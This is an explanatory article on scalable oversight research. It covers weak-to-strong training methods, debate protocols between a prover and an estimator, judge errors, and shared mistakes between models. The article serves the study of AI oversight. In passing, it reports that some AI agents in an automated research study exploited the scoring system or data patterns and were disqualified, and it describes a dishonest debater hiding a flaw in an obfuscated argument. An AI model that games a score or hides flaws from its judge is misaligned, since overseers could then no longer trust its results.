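The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts. However, the pattern could be partly chance, because there were only five runs of each size and the students' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs.

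### When correct labels would have failed too

If a student would not learn even from correct labels, no method for handling the overseer's mistakes can help it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where this happens. The correct answer depends on a single direction in a space of d dimensions, through a curve with no linear or quadratic trend that would help locate the direction. A randomly initialized student starts almost perpendicular to it, with a correlation of around 1/√d. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that if the number of examples is proportional to d, training barely moves the student toward the right direction for large d, even when every label is correct.

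In the theoretical model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabeled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the right one, the student starts in a region where training moves it toward the truth despite the overseer's mistakes. It improves until its error reaches a level that depends on the overseer's bias and the size of the training steps.

Oh and colleagues' student also started from random weights and did well, so pretraining is not always necessary, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Their result applies to hard tasks with a limited number of examples and a particular training procedure. A student that fails under those conditions might succeed with more data.

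They also tested 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, two open language models. At each checkpoint, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on top of it, the student, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The labels came from an overseer model with about a billion parameters. Students built on Pythia's first 15 or so checkpoints generally failed to beat the overseer. Students from later checkpoints did better, until performance leveled off.

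In one set of runs, a student's success correlated strongly (R² ≈ 0.90) with how well a linear probe could extract the relevant concept from the pretrained model. A student limit would produce this pattern, because training a probe on correct labels is much like measuring the true-label ceiling for this kind of student.

A student limit this severe makes PGR misleading. If the overseer is right on 60% of items and the student reaches 52% with either kind of label, PGR is (52 − 60) / (52 − 60) = 1, which is a perfect score even though the student is less accurate than its overseer.

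### How a weak judge can decide hard questions

In debate, a better method can also improve the signal itself. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how much a judge could gain. If two debaters play perfectly, a judge whose number of steps is polynomial in the length of the question can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

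The repeated halving that settled the dispute about counting primes works for any computation of this kind. If Alice claims that a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps ends in "yes", in each round she writes down what the computer's memory contains at the midpoint of the remaining steps. After 100 rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of the debate the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes/no question, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. The transcript itself can be any length. Their main theorem, for questions of n bits, is

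PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

The "/poly" means that the judge may also use a modest amount of fixed advice for each question length. The problems that a judge can decide by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those that debate can decide efficiently at all.

The proof relies on cross-examination. Suppose working through a debate would take the judge m elementary logical operations. Alice does the work instead and writes down the result of every operation. Bob then points to one that does not follow from its inputs, if there is one. The judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which operation Bob chose, and three more for its result and two inputs. This comes to about 23 bits for a million operations and about 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits under any protocol.

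A judge's lack of time or computing power is therefore not necessarily an information limit. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose reasoning is a known series of logical operations. It also covers only the number of bits, not how hard they are to understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result survives with limited debaters or a language model as the judge.

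### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making an obfuscated argument, which hides a flaw among many small claims where neither debater can find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers.

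Suppose Alice claims that a number thousands of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly tell from the Miller–Rabin test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten again. Bob will guess right in all of the first three rounds in only one debate out of a thousand.

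In this example, a simple change of method would be enough, because Bob could take the judge through the Miller–Rabin test. Other false claims may have no such quick disproof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the debaters' roles. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses which one to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

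Bob can answer that exactly one of the claims about the ten ranges is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the number no chance of being prime. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She also gets a reward at the start if her answer matches Bob's estimate for the original question, but Bob is certain that the number is not prime.

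Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some estimator gives probabilities that she can distinguish from the truth, on average, by at most a small margin. The estimator needs more computing power than Alice, but the proof limits how much more. The limit grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten claims, so the protocol has to keep q small. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so training would have to find it some other way.

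The protocol also has to reward an honest Alice, which requires two further assumptions. She must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly, and her argument must be ρ-stable, meaning that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10, because an error in any one of them makes it fail.

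Under these assumptions, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument, whatever Bob does. If the assumptions hold for nearly all questions, and training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, her answers are right with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. Here ε is a small error allowance that also sets how often the assumptions may fail. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

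If Alice's only argument is unstable, she can lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. A long mathematical proof is a natural example, since one wrong step can invalidate it. They suggest having a computer check such proofs.

### When the judge gets the last question wrong

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight methods as reducing harder problems to "easier ones where human judgment can be relied upon". The proofs about debate depend on this reliability. In the halving argument, the judge decides the debate by checking a single step, so a judge who gets that step wrong will pick the wrong winner.

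A judge can get even a small question wrong. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*, including limited attention and biased judgment. Reading only a few bits of a transcript would reduce the demand on attention but would not correct biased judgment.

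A jury may not help, because its members may share mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that juries using the median verdict did not significantly outperform the best single judge on any of seven sets of items. Arguments within a debate can share mistakes too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post about a paper of the same name, warns that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

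*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Geoffrey Irving, 2025) considers what a protocol could do about systematic errors by human judges. Asking again would not correct a judge who is consistently wrong about a question, so the protocol has to reach the answer through other questions. The failure is a method limit if the judge can answer those questions correctly, and an information limit if every argument for the truth ends in a question that the judge gets wrong.

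Irving proposes a debate protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

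Deciding which questions to count is difficult. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but debaters who train to win could learn to steer half of their debates toward that 1%, making the judge wrong about half of the final questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Researchers can record the questions that come up in trained debates, but they would still have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of them.

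A reader of Irving's post raised the opposite worry, that the protocol could be too strict. All the questions about one computer program might make up far less than a fraction ε of the total. Bob could then overrule the judge on every one of them, and Alice could not win even with a true claim. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with the judge's. One suggestion in the replies was to put more resources into some of the questions, for example by giving teams of experts longer to answer them. Another was to raise ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work, then lower it a little, though this would set ε by what is practical rather than by how often the judge is wrong.

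## Weak-to-strong experiments that keep the labels and change the method

If two methods train the same student on the same labels and one scores much higher, the labels did not cause the gap between them. In the earlier example, the overseer is right 70% of the time, the student scores 75% after plain training, and the ceiling with true labels is 90%. If a second method reaches 88% with the same overseer's labels, the attainable ceiling with those labels is at least 88%, so at least 13 of the 15 points missing after plain training were a method limit.

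If a second method also fails with the same labels, that doesn't show that the labels are the limit, since a third method might succeed. A success shows that the first method was the limit only if the second had no extra information. Extra information can come from correct labels for other questions, from the overseer's confidence, or from test scores that researchers look at while choosing between methods. A method can also succeed by largely ignoring the labels and relying on what the student already knows. In that case the labels didn't prevent success, though they may have contributed little to it.

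### The confidence loss and other early methods

Burns and colleagues introduced the weak-to-strong set-up in 2023 and tested it on three kinds of task, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They turned 22 language datasets into yes/no questions, asked models for the best move in chess puzzles, and trained reward models to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

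Plain training on the overseer's labels worked best on the language tasks, where the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess, PGR was close to zero for the smallest overseers but could exceed 0.4 when overseer and student were close in size. On reward modeling, PGR was usually about 0.1.

Burns and colleagues then added a confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its overseer. Instead of training toward the overseer's label alone, it trains toward a mixture:

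target = (1 − α) × overseer's label + α × student's own answer

The student's answer is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the overseer gives a 70% probability that an answer is correct, while the student leans toward "incorrect". Plain training pulls the student toward 0.7. If the weight on the student's own answer, α, is 0.75, as it is for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18, so training reinforces the student's disagreement. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the labels.

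With the smallest overseer and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The labels had not changed, so most of the shortfall under plain training was a method limit. Students trained this way also copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes, which is consistent with this explanation. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

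Very little outside information went into this result. The rounding rule assumed that half of the answers were "yes", which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets, but it usually made little difference. They also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process, so the result does not depend only on tasks they had tuned for.

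On chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, improved results. The same approach gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. For reward modeling, the most effective step was to train the student first on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the preference labels. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Some of those conversations may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have contained information about good answers.

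Burns and colleagues raised PGR on reward modeling to between 0.3 and 0.4 by also stopping training when the student did best on correct labels. They acknowledge that this is cheating, but it shows that the overseer's labels had already produced a better student partway through training, and that further training on them made it worse. More than half of the gap still remained, and the experiment doesn't show whether another method could have closed it.

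Many of their other ideas failed, including stronger regularization, losses designed for noisy labels, and a penalty for answering a rephrased question differently. They had not fully tuned each idea and said that some might still work.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The overseer was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). The team built three test beds of questions with two possible answers: which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a math problem is right, and whether a program is correct. Each had one test set similar to the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source.

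Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. The agents then chose their own experiments and shared what they found. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

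Two of the four baselines used the same labels. One was plain training on the labels, and the other trained only on those the overseer was confident about. These two are the right comparison for methods that start from the same labels, and neither exceeded 0.23. Of the remaining two, one elicited the student's own answers and ignored the overseer, and the other changed the signal by training the student to write critiques that helped the overseer judge.

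One of the agents' simpler methods trains first on the half of the labels that the overseer is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It uses only the labels and the overseer's confidence, which the confident-label baseline also had, yet its PGR was 0.68. The order of training seems to account for most of the difference between the two methods.

### Where the extra information came from

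Two of the more successful methods drew heavily on the student's own knowledge.

The noisy-channel method, which scored 0.78, estimates how the overseer's error rate varies from item to item. It first prompts the untrained student in several ways to pick the better of two responses, shown in both orders, and uses the student's average preference as a first guess at the truth. It then fits a formula for how often the overseer picks each response when that response really is better. The formula depends on the overseer's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the overseer and student agree. The fit finds the error rates that make the overseer's actual labels most probable given the student's first guesses, so it uses no correct answers.

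Bayes' rule then combines the first guess with the label. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the overseer picks B. If this is an item on which the overseer picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 50% of the time when B is better, its choice means little:

P(A better) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 65%

The corrected label favors A. On another item, the overseer is more reliable and picks B 20% of the time when A is better and 90% when B is better. The same calculation gives A only a 34% chance, so the method keeps the overseer's label, B. It then trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates, and corrects the labels again.

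This works only if the student and overseer tend to make different mistakes. If both are biased toward longer responses, they will agree on many wrong answers, and the formula will count these agreements as evidence that the overseer is reliable.

The consistency-based method, which scored 0.93, uses the rule that if response A is better than response B, A is still better when B appears first. The method searches the student's internal activations for a direction that gives confident answers and obeys this rule. The search needs no labels, but the direction it finds only sorts the pairs into two groups, without indicating in which group the first response is better. The method then chooses the interpretation that agrees with the overseer on most items.

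For that step, thousands of labels supply a single bit of information. An overseer only slightly better than chance could also supply it, given enough items. The method also uses the labels to train the student mainly on items where the overseer agrees with the direction the method found. It then makes small random changes to the student's weights, keeps moving toward those that make the student's answers more confident and less dependent on order, and averages the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

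Features other than quality can also satisfy the logical rule. If A is longer than B, it is still longer when B appears first, so a direction that tracked length would obey the rule too. The method therefore needs response quality to stand out more than such features in the student's activations. When it does, the student's own knowledge can make up for a great deal that is missing from the labels.

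### What unlimited scoring adds

The agents could not see the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Each score revealed a little about those answers, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues write that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods rather than to measure the chosen one.

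Picking the best of many runs inflates the reported score even when no agent cheats. If a method's PGR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good runs would score about 0.13 above their average. Luck of this size could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but an agent that builds each new attempt on the best previous one can accumulate more luck than this. Some agents also exploited the scoring system or patterns in the data. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

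The best check is to test the methods on data that wasn't used in the search. Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to the math and coding test beds, adjusting only settings such as the learning rate. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code result is about double the best human-tuned one. Information leaked from the chat test set could not have helped with either. Adjusting the settings leaves some room for selection, but much less than five days of free search does.

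The second method scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate on code. Its success therefore depended on how much the student already knew about the task, so a high PGR on one task does not guarantee that the same overseer and student will do well on another.

The transfer results make it hard to explain the jump by leaked answers alone. They support the conclusion that plain training had left most of the available information unused, at least on chat and math. Five more days of searching showed that the labels could support a PGR well above 0.23, which was reasonable to doubt after the researchers' seven days of tuning. On code, about half of the gap remained, and the cause is unknown.

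### The production trial

Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used the noisy-channel method with Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat responses people find helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, too little to distinguish from noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls the noisy-channel method the agents' most effective, but a different method scored 0.97.

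Bayes' rule shows why the model's faint preferences corrected so few labels. In the example above, a student that was 70% sure of A could overrule an unreliable overseer. If it had been only 51% sure, the result would have been

P(A better) = (0.51 × 0.4) / (0.51 × 0.4 + 0.49 × 0.5) ≈ 45%

and the overseer's choice of B would have stood. When nearly all the student's preferences are this weak, the corrected labels are almost the same as the originals, and the method becomes little more than plain training.

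Wen and colleagues suspected that the model had the relevant knowledge but that their one-token question did not elicit it. Besides letting the model reason first, they could have compared the probabilities it gave to whole responses.

The trial cannot show whether they were right. If Sonnet 4 knew which responses people would prefer but the question did not elicit this knowledge, its measured preferences would be weak and the method would gain nothing. That would be a method limit. The result would be the same under an information limit, where Sonnet 4 knew no more about those preferences than the labels already conveyed. A student limit cannot be ruled out either, because Wen and colleagues reported the gain in points, not as a share of the gap to a model trained on correct labels. If that gap was small, no method could have gained much.

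If a better way of asking produced strong preferences that corrected the labels and improved the student, the original failure would have been a method limit. If it did not, the cause would remain unclear, because some other question or method might still work. The trial also tested only one of the agents' ideas, so it is weak evidence about how the others would do at that scale.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a later success with a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. But the task was to find training data that would fix alignment failures, not to learn from a weaker model's labels, so the result does not resolve the question about Sonnet 4.

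### Learning which labels to believe

Some methods improve on weak labels by using correct labels for other questions. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network to predict whether each of the overseer's labels is right. The network's input is the overseer's internal state as it finishes its answer. They train the network on a dataset with known answers, use it to score the overseer's labels on new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

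The table shows the percent accuracy of several students. "Unfiltered" means training on the same number of weak labels, chosen regardless of their trustworthiness.

| Task | Overseer → student | Untrained student | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
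| Competition math | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Other math problems | Gemma3-1B → Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Unfiltered labels hurt the Llama student, while trusted labels helped it almost as much as correct ones. The overseer had therefore produced enough good labels, and the difficulty was finding them.

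Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success by "recovery", a method's improvement over the untrained student as a share of the improvement from correct labels. PGR instead uses the overseer's accuracy as its baseline. In the first row, unfiltered labels have a recovery of only 12% but a PGR of (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 0.83, where 43.1% is the overseer's accuracy. Even the untrained student would have a PGR of 0.81, so recovery gives a better idea here of what the labels contributed. Recovery is not directly comparable with the 0.97 in Wen and colleagues' study.

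On chess, the Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, mostly because the two sets of labels covered different puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles and replaced the overseer's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it had reached with the overseer's moves. The "correct labels" result in the table was therefore not a true upper bound. The OLMo student, by contrast, remained 13 points below its result with correct labels.

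These experiments change the information as well as the method. The trust function requires correct labels from a related dataset, about 100,000 of them for the general knowledge questions. It also requires access to the overseer's internal state, which researchers do not have when the overseer is a person. For knowledge and math, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used correct answers to the target questions to decide how many labels to keep, but not which ones. They used the same number for every filtering method.

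Even a little outside information can help. In the first row of the table, the student reached 75.1% when labels were chosen by the overseer's confidence, and 77.9% when the researchers showed the overseer five worked examples before measuring that confidence. With the full trust function, the student reached 80.9%. The researchers did not train the student directly on the related dataset in any of these comparisons, so the results do not show how much it would have gained from that dataset's correct labels alone.

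*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a comparison closer to this. Lang and colleagues use correct answers from ARC, a set of school science questions, to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the overseer's label, which is first smoothed by moving it slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

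The next table gives PGR on three other datasets, with a 1.8-billion-parameter overseer and a 14-billion-parameter student from the Qwen family. SciQ covers science, BoolQ reading comprehension, and CosmosQA commonsense reasoning.

| Method | Correct ARC answers used? | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | No | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
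| Smoothing only | No | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Weak labels, with ARC as a side task | Yes | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full selective method | Yes | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The selective method raised the SciQ result from 0.45 to 0.71, but a student that learned from ARC as a side task and still trained on every weak label reached 0.64. That student had the same outside information, so the fair measure of the selective method is its lead over that student. The lead is 0.07 on SciQ, 0.08 on BoolQ and 0.15 on CosmosQA. On SciQ this is only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, so it could be noise.

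Smoothing uses no outside answers, only the weak labels and the student's estimate of which questions are similar, so its gains on SciQ and BoolQ are the clearer evidence of a method limit. When the overseer was GPT-2, a much weaker model, even the full method had a PGR of 0.15 on BoolQ, and the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its overseer. Either an information limit or a method poorly suited to the task could explain these results.

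Outside labels also have to come from questions similar enough to the ones the classifier will be used on. A classifier trained on ARC predicted quite well whether the student knew the answers to SciQ questions, but did no better than chance on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found much the same when they trained a trust function on chess and applied it to knowledge questions.

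A change of dataset can hurt performance more than weak labels do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on kinds of data they did not see in training, and compares them with models trained on correct labels for the new data. Plain weak-to-strong training fell short by 6.37 points on average. A model trained on correct labels for the original data would have fallen short by 5.22 points, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15. ANCHOR, the best of the four methods, cut that part to 0.23 points but was still 5.45 points short overall. Handling the weak labels better could therefore improve the model only slightly more, because almost all of the remaining shortfall would exist even with correct labels for the original data.

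## Weak-to-strong experiments that keep the method and change the labels

Suppose two copies of a student go through the same training, but one gets a weak overseer's labels and the other gets better ones. If the second copy scores higher, the labels caused the difference. This doesn't prove that the weak labels had hit an information limit, because another training method might have extracted more information from them. A third copy, trained on a signal with no information, shows how much of the gain would have happened anyway.

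### Equal error rates, different patterns

Burns and colleagues built artificial overseers to test whether the pattern of an overseer's mistakes matters as well as their number. In the simplest experiment, a mid-sized language model turned science questions into lists of features, and the researchers trained linear classifiers on those features to serve as overseer and student. The student could use every feature but the overseer only some, so the student could reproduce all of the overseer's answers. After training on about 13,000 of the overseer's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the overseer. It also agreed with the overseer more often than the overseer was right, so it must have copied some of the overseer's mistakes.

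The second version used labels of the same accuracy, made by flipping correct labels at random. The same student was much more accurate than these labels. The third version added random flips to the labels of an overseer that used 300 features. The student was almost as accurate as that overseer's labels were before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of noise predicts.

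Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels for fine-tuning whole language models, all with the same error rate. One set had a real weak model's mistakes, and another had random ones. Other sets had wrong labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions that a student trained on correct labels found hardest or was most confident about. The results varied widely. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them even faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes.

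The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a student will learn. But label errors that follow an easily copied pattern don't necessarily destroy information, since anyone who knew the pattern could reverse the wrong labels.

Another experiment shows that a method limit alone can bring PGR close to zero. Burns and colleagues gave away the overseer's answer in a sentence added to every question, so the student could simply copy the answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The labels and the student's prior knowledge had not changed, so no information was lost, and deleting the sentence would have brought back the earlier results.

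EleutherAI attributes weak-to-strong generalization to the student's initial inclination toward the truth. The labels fit the overseer's own way of answering better than they fit the truth, so the student learns the truth only if that inclination is strong. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes than smaller ones. They warn that this may not hold for human overseers. Pretraining teaches language models to predict what people write but not to imitate small models, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy.

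### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

More accurate labels help when the training stays the same. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained students on eight kinds of task, and the students did better with larger overseers. They did best when the researchers kept only the overseer's correct labels. Adding the wrong labels back lowered the students' scores, despite providing more examples. The researchers needed the right answers to remove the wrong labels, so this comparison shows how much the errors lower scores, but no one could use the same filtering on unsolved questions.

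Because correct labels are usually expensive, Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between correct and weak ones. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents. The overseer was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3 8B, which trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best mix at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

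| Budget | Student's accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. With a very small budget, buying only weak labels works best, because a handful of correct ones cannot teach the student the task. With a medium budget, the student can learn most of what it can from weak labels, and further money is better spent on correct ones. With a large budget, buying only correct labels works best. The middle regime was less pronounced when a better overseer supplied the weak labels.

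If a student stops improving on weak labels and then improves on correct ones, it had not reached a student limit. The weak labels may have run out of information, or the training method may have been unable to use what was left. Mallen and Belrose tried changing the method by putting two examples with weak labels before each question. This raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65 without any correct labels, but made no difference at $257.

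Larger students needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. Ten were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% accuracy. Ten yes/no labels carry at most ten bits, so almost all of that accuracy must have come from knowledge already in the model. GPT-4o-mini had gone through further training after pretraining, which may have made its knowledge especially easy to bring out.

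### When overseer and student share mistakes

An overseer can be accurate and still have little to teach a student that makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its stated probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

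Goel and colleagues trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from overseers with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The less similar the two models were before training, the more the student gained (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. It shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between overseer and student, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that this is only a correlation. To test for causation, they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

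Goel and colleagues argue that an overseer can supply knowledge a student lacks, and so raise the student's accuracy above the usual ceiling, which is the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels. On average, their students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on the overseer's labels, compared with 86.3% after training on correct ones. They estimate that a student could reach 89.2% if it could also use everything that only the overseer got right.

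That higher figure is not an attainable ceiling, because it counts a question as solvable if either the overseer or the correctly trained student gets it right. Reaching it would require knowing which of them to believe whenever they disagree. An overseer that answered yes/no questions by tossing a coin would be right on half of the correctly trained student's mistakes, so the same count would raise the ceiling to about 93% even though the overseer's labels contained no information.

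Better evidence comes from the questions that the overseer got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Students trained on the overseer's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge gained from the overseer. Some of these correct answers could be due to chance, since a second student trained on correct labels would also get some of the first one's mistakes right. On the questions that the overseer got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on the overseer's labels answered 71.9% correctly. The students' own knowledge therefore seems to have mattered more than the overseer's, but the true-label ceiling is not a strict maximum.

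Among the 130 language models that Goel and colleagues compared, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for any method that treats agreement between models as a sign that they are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, where two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

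false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate pair can therefore be better than a less correlated one.

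Gorbett and colleagues found similar results when they compared 15 open models on five datasets. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from each model's internal activations whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

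Measuring false agreement normally requires correct labels, but Gorbett and colleagues can prove without them that some exists. They give both models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, whichever claim is false. The rate at which this happens is the consistency floor, a minimum estimate of false agreement.

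In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and no check for contradictions can distinguish them from correct ones. A high floor is therefore a clear warning, but a floor of zero doesn't rule out shared errors. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' written answers.

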